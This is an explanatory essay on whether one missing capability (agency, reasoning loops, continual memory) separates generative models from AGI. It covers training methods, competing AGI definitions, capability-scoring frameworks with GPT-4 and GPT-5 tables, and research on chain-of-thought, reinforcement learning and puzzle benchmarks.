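# Is one missing ingredient all that separates generative models from artificial general intelligence?

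## The question and the background it needs

A generative model is a neural network trained to predict or produce data such as text, images or computer code. The most familiar examples are large language models, the networks inside chatbots such as ChatGPT. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that can do the full range of cognitive tasks people can do, and several AI companies say they aim to build one. Since about 2022, researchers and onlookers have argued over how far generative models are from AGI. Some of them think these models already have most of what AGI needs and lack a single key ingredient.

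An early version of the argument comes from an online AI forum. On 30 April 2022, a member posted a link to Flamingo, a model that the AI company DeepMind had announced two days earlier. Flamingo accepted images, video and text as input and produced text. One participant felt that such models still lacked something, however impressive they became, and asked whether one "missing thing" separated generative models from AGI or whether these models were not on the path to AGI at all.

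The same participant proposed three candidates. The first was agency, meaning the pursuit of a goal through a sequence of self-chosen actions whose results affect the next action. Models that appeared to speak like people already existed, yet nobody could train a robot to do most of what a person could train a monkey to do. The second was code generation, which GitHub's programming assistant Copilot then offered in a simple form. The participant immediately doubted this candidate, because the obvious use of a very good code-writing model would be to have it program a real AGI, which doesn't explain how to build one. The third, which the participant was watching most closely, was a feedback loop for multistep reasoning. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguishes fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Generative models seemed to many people to have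 only System 1, and a loop that fed a model's output back for further work might supply System 2.

One participant disputed the third candidate. Google had just published results for PaLM, a very large language model, and enthusiasts had been collecting cases in which models worked through a problem in writing. To this participant, deliberate reasoning already seemed to emerge in very large models, with no new mechanism. If anything was missing, the participant thought, it was more likely to be in how models represent knowledge. People seem to form, from the start, mental models whose parts correspond to how a thing works, and they can recombine those parts. A neural network needs millions of examples to do the same. A defect of that kind would show up as weak extrapolation, poor learning from single examples, shaky causal reasoning and bad long-term planning all at once, so a long list of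 failures is compatible with one underlying cause.

Others doubted that anyone could tell how much was missing. One participant argued that people judge a machine by how much it reminds them of themselves, so a large step towards general intelligence might go unnoticed and a small one might look enormous. The same participant added that human evolution is little evidence that the remaining steps are easy, because only creatures for whom all the steps had happened would be around to ask, however improbable those steps were. A few weeks later, in a discussion of another DeepMind model, someone suggested that the only thing missing might be more parameters and more processors.

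The participants were reporting intuitions, mostly about systems they had seen only in published examples, so none of this was evidence for any candidate. But the proposals were concrete enough for engineers to test later, and people have since added others, mainly learning after deployment, learning from few examples, and internal models of how the world works. Judging them requires some knowledge of how a generative model is made and what happens when someone uses it.

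### How a generative model is trained and used

Training a language model begins with prediction. Software cuts a large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network must assign a probability to every possible next token given the ones before it. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that start out random. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_T, the training procedure tries to reduce the quantity

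L = −Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

that is, the sum over all positions of the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that in fact came next. A network that gave the right token a probability of one half incurs a penalty of about 0.69 at that position; at a probability of one in a hundred the penalty is about 4.6. The procedure works out, for each weight, which small change would lower the total, makes that change, and moves on to more text.

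Flamingo was trained in the same way. Lecture slides from Yale NLP, a language-processing group at Yale University, give its training objective as the negative log-likelihood of text, which is the quantity above except that the network can also condition on images and video. The data included web pages that mix pictures with writing, 1.8 billion images or videos paired with captions, and 27 million short captioned videos. About 70 billion of the model's weights handled language, and 10 billion handled vision and its connection to language. The language part was Chinchilla, an earlier DeepMind model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, according to Import AI (2022), a newsletter on AI research. Chinchilla outperformed larger models because it was trained on more text. DeepMind's researchers concluded that as the available computation increases, the number of weights and the number of training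 tokens should grow in equal proportion. Since the computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the product of the two, four times the computation is enough to train a model twice as large on twice as much text.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks predicting the next word is a special task because doing it well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world (Musser, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, September 2026). The last word of a detective story's final chapter may be the murderer's name, and predicting it well takes some grasp of the plot. People dispute how much understanding prediction requires, but the idea that it requires some is the main reason anyone expected a text predictor to lead towards AGI.

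Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed, so conversations do not change them. A user supplies some text, the network computes probabilities for the next token, software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The model can only take into account what fits in its context window, which holds the user's input, any documents supplied and the output so far. Information outside the window can influence the answer only if training left a trace of it in the weights.

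A model can nonetheless pick up a task from material in its context window. In 2022, most visual models needed tens of thousands of examples and retraining for each new task. *Tackling multiple tasks with a single visual language model* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) presented Flamingo as a system that could manage with a handful of examples and no further training. The examples were placed in the context window, and the model continued the pattern.

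A sample dialogue in *Flamingo* (2022) shows how much a model's output depends on its context window. The researchers showed the model images of colour names written in letters of various colours. Its output correctly identified the Stroop test, in which people respond more slowly when the word and the colour of its letters disagree. When the researchers asked how the model itself did on the test, it generated the reply that the mismatch did not affect it. This puzzled a forum member, who expected a system that imitates human writing to claim the human weakness. Another member found the explanation in the paper's appendix. Before the dialogue, the researchers had placed a description of a conversation between a person and an intelligent visual AI, with three sample exchanges. After that opening, a denial is the more probable continuation, so it is almost no evidence of whether the model had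 any insight into itself.

A network trained only to predict text will continue a question with more questions if that is what such text usually looks like. Developers therefore add a second stage of training, much of it reinforcement learning (RL), or training by trial and reward. In one version, people compare answers, and a second network learns to predict their preferences and supplies the reward. In another, RL with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether the answer is right, which is practical for mathematics problems with known solutions and for code that has to pass tests. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. If a success earns 1 and a failure 0, the average reward is 0.25. A common method subtracts that average from each attempt's reward, giving +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure, then adjusts the weights to make the token sequences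 in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failed attempts less probable. This second stage moves the model from producing likely text towards producing text that earns reward, including intermediate steps that no person wrote for it to copy.

Finally, the harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. If a user wants a program repaired, the model produces a request, in an agreed format, to run the program's tests. The harness runs them, adds the results to the context window and calls the model again, repeating this until the tests pass or someone stops it. The model itself still only produces the next token from its context. The harness matters for any claim about a missing ingredient because the whole system may have a capability that the model lacks. For example, a harness that saves notes to a file and loads them the next day provides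 a sort of memory without changing the model's weights, and people disagree about whether that counts as learning.

### From 2022 to late 2026

The models of spring 2022 were startling by the standards of a few years earlier. They could caption pictures, answer questions about them, hold a short conversation and complete simple pieces of code. In May 2022 DeepMind published *A Generalist Agent*, which described Gato, a single network with one set of weights that played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. The context determined whether it output words, button presses or forces for the arm's joints. One forum member joked that their 2018 self would have demanded to know why Flamingo didn't already count as AGI.

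The models of 2022 made elementary mistakes in arithmetic and logic, and they had no reliable way to notice an error and go back to correct it. Harnesses were rudimentary, so models seldom carried out tasks of more than a few steps. Context windows were small. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had a window of about 2,000 tokens, or a few pages. Robots lagged well behind the models that worked on text and images. On the same day as the Flamingo discussion, another member of the forum asked why deep learning had not yet generated significant economic value.

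The leading systems of late 2026 are still generative models, but prediction is now only part of how developers make them and of what users get. Developers train them with extensive reinforcement learning, the models write out long intermediate steps before answering, and harnesses let them run programs, search for information and work through many turns without a person stepping in. Musser notes that they can call on other computational modules to make up for their weaknesses. OpenAI released its model Astra in September 2026 and suggested that AGI had arrived or was close. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who took up the term AGI when the field was out of favour, told Musser that Astra was faster than he was but did nothing he could not do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. This is one user's impression, and Goertzel's expertise makes his own abilities a high standard for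 comparison. What such a system still lacks depends largely on how AGI is defined.

### Three definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A system could therefore be very poor at some human ability and still qualify, if the ability matters little to the economy or the system can get the same results another way. By this definition, an ingredient is missing only if its absence keeps AI below human performance in a large share of paid work. Agency is a special case because the definition explicitly requires autonomy. If physical labour counts, the weakness of robots is also a serious gap.

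Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, defines AGI more strictly, as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that people have. A system that lacks even one doesn't qualify, however much it earns and however well it does everything else. This definition gives the most support to the idea that something is missing, but no special support to the idea that only one thing is. Anyone who applies it has to decide what the capabilities are (one later proposal scores ten), and a more detailed list will tend to reveal more gaps.

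The third definition requires generality but no particular level of ability. Musser describes these as separate dimensions, since a pocket calculator is superhuman at one narrow task and the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig defended this view in a 2023 essay, arguing that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. If their definition is right, AGI arrived some years ago with no ingredient missing, and the candidates from 2022 are proposals for improving a system that is already general.

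Some complaints about current models are hard to place under any of these headings. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the entire internet, and would learn and reason better than people after reading far less. His objection is about how a system acquires its abilities. Under OpenAI's definition, that hardly matters unless the expense makes the work uneconomic or the data runs out, and under the third definition it doesn't matter at all. Under Hassabis's, it could be decisive, because learning a lot from a little is one of the things people can do.

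## What it means for one ingredient to be missing

People who think a single ingredient separates current systems from AGI, however they define it, have to accept four claims: current systems lack the ingredient, AGI requires it, adding it to current systems would produce AGI, and nothing else is missing. It is easy to argue for the first two and take the other two for granted.

A candidate ingredient can meet one condition and fail another. Language models have no sense of smell, but a system could presumably do the full range of cognitive tasks without one. Any AGI would have to read and write well, but current models already do. Suppose AGI needs both to understand speech and to remember what happened yesterday, and a system can do neither. Memory is then missing and necessary, but adding it wouldn't be enough, because the system still couldn't follow a spoken instruction.

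Adding one ingredient could complete AGI even if it was not the only thing missing. Suppose a system lacked both spatial reasoning and the ability to learn from experience as well as people do. If it gained that ability, it might use it to pick up spatial reasoning. Conversely, adding the only missing ingredient might not complete AGI, because the parts might not work together. In the discussion under *Real AGI*, an online post that lists the capacities of a fully general mind, one participant recalled working on two large projects to join the components of a cognitive system, and agreed that it had been a nightmare. This participant expected language models to make the job easier, since a fairly general component can direct the others. Another thought joining the components would remain a bottleneck, because a system would have to learn the connections between its parts and engineers could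 not simply write them.

### Capabilities, mechanisms and weaknesses

The word "ingredient" can mean a capability, which is something a system can do, or the mechanism that produces it. For example, recalling last week's meeting is a capability, and two mechanisms that might provide it are saving notes to a file and adjusting the weights after each conversation. The distinction affects how many ingredients people count as missing, because one mechanism can produce many capabilities. The forum participant who blamed the representation of knowledge in 2022 assumed that it could.

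Adding a missing mechanism can also fail to produce the capability people want from it. *Continual Learning*, an online essay that treats continual learning as the missing piece of AGI, gives the example of the Neural Turing Machine, a network that can write facts to an external memory and read them back. Such a network shows that storage is possible, but a system that learns also has to generalise from what it stores and adapt to new tasks.

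Many of the abilities that current systems are said to lack are weak more than absent. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) sorts the gaps into five groups: keeping track of a changing situation, pursuing goals, monitoring one's own work, interacting with an environment, and learning. It describes many of these functions as fragmented or weakly developed, and some as absent. If that is right, whether current systems lack an ingredient is often a question of degree.

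On a task with many steps, a small weakness can have the same effect as a missing ingredient. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from errors will finish a 100-step task about 37% of the time. One that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish about 90% of the time. Someone who saw only the results on long tasks might conclude that the second system had an extra ingredient, when it only made fewer mistakes. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) raise the related problem that two models can have the same average score even if one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails trivial ones. They would judge models by how broadly and reliably they perform, without assuming a hidden trait called intelligence. On their view, there may be no missing ingredient, and models may just not perform well enough yet on some tasks.

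### Ten abilities and one zero

Checking that nothing else is missing requires a list of what AGI needs. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a list of ten abilities. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and level of its cognitive skills. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results by looking at which scores rise and fall together. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 counts as AGI. The definition excludes physical skills, and the score is not meant to predict economic value.

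| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

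Long-term memory storage is the ability to retain new information from recent experience. In the sample tests, a system has to name someone it met the day before, or format a balance sheet to a standard that came up earlier in the week.

GPT-5 fell 43 points short of AGI, and memory storage accounts for only 10 of them, so perfect memory storage with no other change would have raised its score only to 67. Memory storage looks like the missing ingredient because it is GPT-5's only zero, and *Continual Learning* draws roughly that conclusion. GPT-4's results are another reason for caution about it. GPT-4 had four zeros, and GPT-5 improved on three of them, including reasoning, one of the candidates from 2022, without coming close to AGI by this definition.

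The single-ingredient claim is more careful when it counts missing methods instead of missing points. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) sorts the remaining gaps by the size of the advance each would take: ordinary research and engineering, a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models, or a shift on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind current language models. Khoja (who also worked on the definition) and Hiscott think memory storage needs a breakthrough and ordinary engineering can probably close the other gaps, partly because progress has been fast. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024 scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%. On this view, many capabilities are missing, but only memory storage lacks a known method. That is a prediction, and fast progress toward the human average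 does not guarantee that the same methods will reach it.

The scores are rough. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed test, and accept that different graders may reach different totals. *Continual Learning* criticizes them for giving little detail on how they scored individual abilities. The scores are also dated. In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still covered only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the zero for memory storage describes the models of 2025. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind have proposed their own list of ten faculties for comparing AI systems with people. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced that framework in March, in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, and launched a public hackathon to build the tests it needs.

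### How much damage one gap does

How much one weak ability holds back a system depends on whether a task needs that ability or can be done with others instead. Suppose a system has four abilities that fail independently, three of which work 90% of the time and one 10%. If a task needs all four, the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 7%. If any one of the four is enough, the chance is 99.9%.

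A gap in one ability can also make a sound one look defective. Khoja and Hiscott report that AI models did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual reasoning test, when they saw the puzzles as images. Given text descriptions of the same puzzles, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. Apparently, the models could reason well enough, but poor perception of the images lowered their scores.

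Hendrycks and colleagues compare an artificial mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, but their score is an arithmetic mean of ten ability scores, so a complete failure in one ability lowers it by at most 10 points. They acknowledge that a system with no memory storage could score 90% even though its amnesia would severely limit what it could do. They therefore recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total.

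Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the arithmetic mean with a family of averages. For n abilities with scores s₁ to s_n, the average is

M_p = ((s₁^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p).

The number p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the scores. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score. Consider a system with nine abilities at 90% and a tenth that varies:

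| Tenth ability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 81% | 57% | 9% |
| 10% | 82% | 72% | 50% |
| 50% | 86% | 85% | 83% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

When the tenth ability scores 0, the choice of average determines whether the overall score also falls to 0. Once that ability reaches 50%, the choice makes little difference. The geometric mean also jumps from 0 to 57% when the tenth ability rises from 0 to 1%, so the overall score depends heavily on whether a very low score is truly zero, which a rough test can't establish.

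Fourati's own measure averages M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%, based on an earlier version of the scores in which GPT-5's total was 58%. A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for the tenth would get 90% by the arithmetic mean but less than 40% by Fourati's measure. A single zero would make M_p equal 0 whenever p is 0 or less, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth. The choice of replacement affects the results. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% instead of 0, and it would be about 10% with a replacement a hundred times smaller. In support of the measure, Fourati notes that GPT-5's 24% is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. But percentages on unrelated scales can be close by coincidence, and ARC-AGI-2 does not test what a system remembers from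 one day to the next.

The number of fatal gaps also depends on how the abilities are divided. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that an older version of the human classification treated memory storage and retrieval as a single factor. If GPT-5's 0% for storage and 40% for retrieval are averaged into one score of 20%, the zero disappears, and the geometric mean of the nine resulting abilities is about 54%. Finer divisions add gaps. When Fourati took geometric means of the skills within each ability, GPT-5's auditory processing score fell from about 60% to almost nothing, because the model recognised speech well but scored zero on skills such as rhythm and musical judgement.

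Strict averages also assume that every ability on the list is essential. A person deaf from birth might score zero for auditory processing, which would reduce the geometric mean to zero, but nobody would conclude that the person lacked general intelligence. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, proposes giving more weight to the abilities that the others depend on most. Reynolds argues that a slow system can still learn over time, whereas one that retains nothing cannot build on experience. Yet the paper's illustrative weights give memory storage only 7% of the total, less than before, and would raise GPT-5's score to about 64%. The weights rely largely on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence among people. Since nearly everyone can form new memories, we can learn little from those correlations about a mind that can't.

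### Substitutes for a missing ability

A strict average makes sense only if strengths can't make up for weaknesses, but sometimes they can. Developers use long context windows in place of memory, putting in an entire codebase or a long record of earlier work so that the model can draw on it without having learned it. They also use search to make up for unreliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that relying on the window is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. This is plausible, but they don't measure where the failure begins, and their objection has little force against a job that fits comfortably in the window, as an afternoon's work may.

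Reynolds suggests finding out whether a support extends an ability or merely imitates it by testing the system with its supports intact, then degraded, then removed. In an invented example, one system's retrieval score goes from 80% to 70% to 65%, which Reynolds counts as genuine compensation, like a person's use of a notebook. Another system's score drops from 80% to 45% to 20%, which suggests that most of its performance came from the support. The test is good for finding out how a system would cope if its supports failed. It is less convincing as a test of whether the system has the ability, because people would also fail if the tester switched off the part of the brain that forms new memories. The tester has to decide beforehand what belongs to the system and what is a support, and people disagree about which of these a model's harness is.

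Whether an ingredient in the harness counts as supplied therefore depends on what has to be generally intelligent. OpenAI's definition concerns systems and the work they can do, so a harness that comes with the model should count. It could also count under Hassabis's definition, if the model and harness together really have the capability. It seems reasonable to require that the harness also be general, because if people have to write a new one for each kind of task, they are supplying some of the generality themselves.

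Harnesses have helped models in some experiments but not in others. *PRO-LONG* (2026) presents a simple harness that keeps a lossless record of earlier events and encourages the model to analyse them with code. With it, existing models scored up to 97.4% on the public part of ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games, although two of the models came out after the games did and may have had an advantage. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models on long tasks with and without a scratchpad for memory. None of them did better with the scratchpad, and six did worse. Kimi K2.5 fell the most, from 0.85 to 0.71 on the study's performance scale. So adding a memory mechanism to a system can make it worse, even if it lacks memory. The success on ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't prove that a harness can provide long-term memory, since a record of the current game is different from a skill that a system keeps for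 weeks and applies elsewhere.

### Capabilities that imply all the others

Some candidates meet the conditions too easily. Computer scientists call certain problems NP-complete because a fast method for any one of them would yield a fast method for every problem in a very large class. By analogy, a capability is AGI-complete if any system that had it must also have every other capability AGI needs. One example is the ability to do any job at a computer as well as the person who now does it, since those jobs together require reasoning, memory, learning and much else. Some people have thought that full command of language is another.

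If someone proposes an AGI-complete capability as the missing ingredient, AGI follows by definition once a system has it. But the proposal is uninformative, because it gives engineers nothing in particular to build and is compatible with one missing mechanism or twenty. It also does not satisfy the condition that nothing else is missing, because any number of other gaps may be hidden inside that one capability.

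*Real AGI* argues that full generality implies reasoning, reflection, autonomy and continuous learning, since a mind that can think about anything can think about its own thinking and about subjects that were absent from its training. If so, AGI needs all four capacities, but gaining one wouldn't necessarily bring the others, because a system might learn continuously and still reason badly. The post also suggests that the capacities strengthen one another. For example, a system that remembers the results of slow reasoning can reason more efficiently next time. The claim that the capacities strengthen one another could turn out to be false, so it is more informative than a definition.

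A proposed missing ingredient can become AGI-complete when its supporters broaden its definition. Engineers can test for continual learning in the narrow sense of retaining new facts for a week, and a system could have that ability and still be hopeless at spatial reasoning. If supporters broaden the term to mean learning anything a person can learn, as well as a person can, then a system with continual learning would be an AGI, but only because the definition already includes AGI. A sign that a definition has become this broad is that an engineer couldn't test for the ingredient without testing for AGI itself.

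## Reasoning loops

Of the candidates for the missing ingredient, the forum participant of 2022 was watching a feedback loop for multistep reasoning most closely. The idea is specific enough to test, and engineers have since built such loops in several ways, so what people expected can be compared with what happened.

The argument for reasoning loops starts from Kahneman's two systems of thought. A person reads a word on a sign without trying (System 1) but has to work out 38 × 47 in stages, keeping track of partial results (System 2). The language models of 2022 did the same amount of work for every token. GPT-3 passed each token through 96 layers, or successive stages of computation, whether it was asked to name the capital of France or to check if a ten-digit number was prime. If general intelligence includes the ability to keep working on a hard problem, such a network lacks something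 that more training data won't supply.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, put this case to machine-learning researchers in a December 2019 lecture, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*. He thought deep learning had done well at fast, intuitive tasks and should move on to slow, sequential ones. Besides extra computing time, he wanted networks to recombine familiar concepts in unfamiliar situations and to represent causes, and a loop might provide neither ability. Kahneman described the two systems as useful fictions, not parts of the brain, so the analogy can't show that AI needs a second mechanism, though the theory of computation offers a firmer reason to think it does.

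### What a network can compute in one pass

Current language models are transformers, which process all the tokens at once within each layer and have the same number of layers however long the text is. A longer text therefore gets more parallel computation but no more sequential computation.

Suppose five cups in a row hold the letters A, B, C, D and E, and someone reads out a list of swaps. Swapping the contents of cups 1 and 3 gives C B A D E. Swapping 2 and 3 then gives C A B D E, and swapping 1 and 5 gives E A B D C. Each swap is easy, but its result depends on all the swaps before it. A network that must answer in one pass can't follow the swaps one at a time if there are more of them than it has layers. It could instead combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, pairs into fours, and so on. A thousand swaps would take ten rounds, and a million twenty. But the number of rounds still grows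 with the length of the list, and the network has a fixed number of layers.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) made the limit precise. It proved that if a transformer has a fixed depth, and the number of bits in its internal numbers grows only as the logarithm of the text's length, then every problem it can solve in one pass belongs to a class called TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems with a constant number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of the input's length, if some gates can take a majority vote among their inputs. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that tracking rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class that lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Most specialists believe, but nobody has proved, that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰. If they are right, no such transformer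 can track arbitrarily long lists of swaps in one pass, whatever its weights.

A model can avoid this limit by writing down the arrangement after each swap. Each step then takes a small, fixed amount of work, because the model needs only the last arrangement and the next swap. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues proved that, roughly speaking, a transformer that writes T intermediate steps can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. They also trained small transformers on tasks of this kind. Shallow networks did poorly when they had to answer at once, but far better when they learned to write out the steps.

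In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a model gains little if its number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the length, the model can track the swaps. If it can grow as any power of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows the same way.

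These theorems concern inputs of unlimited length, so a deep network might still track a few hundred swaps in one pass by combining them in pairs. Few people could follow that many without pencil and paper. The theorems also show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Still, they give good reason to think that AGI needs some way to compute for longer on longer problems. They give no reason to prefer a particular method, since written steps, repeated passes through the same layers, or a call to an ordinary computer program would each work for the cups.

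### Loops through written text

A user can create a loop without changing the model, because a language model takes its own earlier output as input. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user puts a few worked examples in the context window, each with a question, some intermediate steps and an answer, followed by the new question. The model continues the pattern by generating its own steps, one token at a time, so its partial results are in the context window when it generates the answer.

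Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried this on school arithmetic problems in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Google's PaLM solved about 18% of the problems when the eight examples in its prompt contained only questions and answers, and about 57% when they also included the steps. The researchers tested two other explanations. A row of dots in place of the steps should have helped if the model only needed more computation, and steps placed after the answer should have helped if they only reminded the model of relevant knowledge. Neither variant did much better than ordinary prompting, so the model apparently used the content of the steps. The gains appeared only in models with roughly 100 billion weights or more, which supports the participant's 2022 view that deliberate reasoning was already emerging in very large models.

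A model prompted to reason in steps tended to build on its wrong steps. People seldom publish their false starts, so a model that imitates published solutions has few examples of someone noticing a mistake and going back. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent model whose developers used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve its chain of thought. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, while its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. Accuracy rose with the amount of reinforcement learning and with the time o1 spent on each problem.

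OpenAI did not publish its method. The Chinese company DeepSeek did publish one in January 2025, in *DeepSeek-R1*. The simplest version, R1-Zero, started from a model trained only to predict text, and its training repeated these steps:

1. Give the model a problem with a known answer, and ask for reasoning followed by a final answer in a set format.
2. Collect a group of separate attempts at the same problem.
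3. Have a program reward each attempt for a correct answer and the right format, with no reward for individual steps.
4. Subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divide the result by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary.
5. Adjust the weights to favour the higher-scoring attempts, with a limit on how far one update can go.

In the earlier example of two correct attempts out of eight, dividing by the standard deviation turns the scores of +0.75 and −0.25 into about +1.73 and −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, it scores about +2.65, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

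R1-Zero's accuracy on the same AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Its chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model began to re-examine earlier steps and try other approaches. DeepSeek had not rewarded length or self-correction, so these behaviors presumably became more common because they led to correct answers. This is close to what the 2022 participant had hoped for, and it did not require a new kind of network.

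### Loops inside the network

A reasoning loop that runs through written text passes little information from one step to the next. A transformer's internal state at each position consists of thousands of numbers, but a token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. Some researchers therefore feed the internal state back into the model directly.

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model of this kind with 3.5 billion weights. Two layers first convert the text into an internal form. A block of four layers then combines that form with a working state, which begins as random numbers, and produces a new working state. The model runs this block repeatedly, and two final layers turn the last state into probabilities for the next token. With 32 repetitions, the computation uses 2 + (4 × 32) + 2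 = 132 layers, although the model stores weights for only eight. During training, the researchers varied the number of repetitions at random so that users could later choose how much computation to use. The model's answers to easy questions stopped improving after a few repetitions, while its answers to arithmetic problems kept improving for longer.

The Tiny Recursive Model, which Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) presented in *Less is More*, takes the idea to an extreme. It has two layers and at most seven million weights, and it solves puzzles by revising a draft:

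1. Start with the puzzle, a draft answer and a scratch state, all in the form of numbers.
2. Run the network six times on all three, changing only the scratch state.
3. Run it once on the draft and the scratch state, changing only the draft.
4. Go through the second and third steps three times. In training, then compare the draft with the correct answer and adjust the weights.
5. Keep the new draft and scratch state and start another round, up to a maximum of 16.

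One version solved 87.4% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles after training on 1,000 puzzles and rearranged copies of them. Large reasoning models of early 2025 solved none of the puzzles in that set when they had to write out the answer themselves. But the tiny network needs separate training for each kind of puzzle and can't do anything else. The language models of 2022 could attempt almost any task in words with only a rudimentary loop, so the loop and the generality seem to have different sources.

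Akinrele and colleagues point out another limit. Most methods that reason in an internal state keep that state only while they process a single sequence. A system can therefore spend an hour on a problem and start the next conversation with nothing it learned, unless its harness saved notes.

### What the puzzle experiments measured

A model that writes long chains of thought and gets good results may still not be reasoning in a way that extends to harder problems. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple raised this doubt in *The Illusion of Thinking*, using four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise gradually and a simulator that checked every move. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves and 10 take 1,023.

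The researchers compared reasoning models with versions that answered directly, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The direct versions did as well or better on easy puzzles, while the reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain puzzle size, both kinds failed almost every time. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of their token allowance left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference. The researchers took these results as evidence of a basic barrier to general reasoning.

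Alex Lawsen answered within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), with the AI model Claude Opus as co-author. Lawsen later said that the reply had begun as a joke and contained errors, but two of its objections were serious. The first was that the longest solutions exceeded the limit of 64,000 tokens. The solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves, which takes more than 300,000 tokens at about ten tokens a move. The second was that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, six or more pairs of travellers cannot cross under the rules in a boat that holds three, yet the study counted the models' answers to such cases as failures.

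The objection about space applies to only some of the results. The models were already failing at ten disks, where the solution needs roughly 10,000 tokens, well within the limit. But a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete all 1,023 moves only about 36% of the time, so failing at ten disks doesn't show that it misunderstood the puzzle. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) repeated two of the experiments. The models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages. But once the impossible river crossings were removed, the models solved cases with more than 100 pairs.

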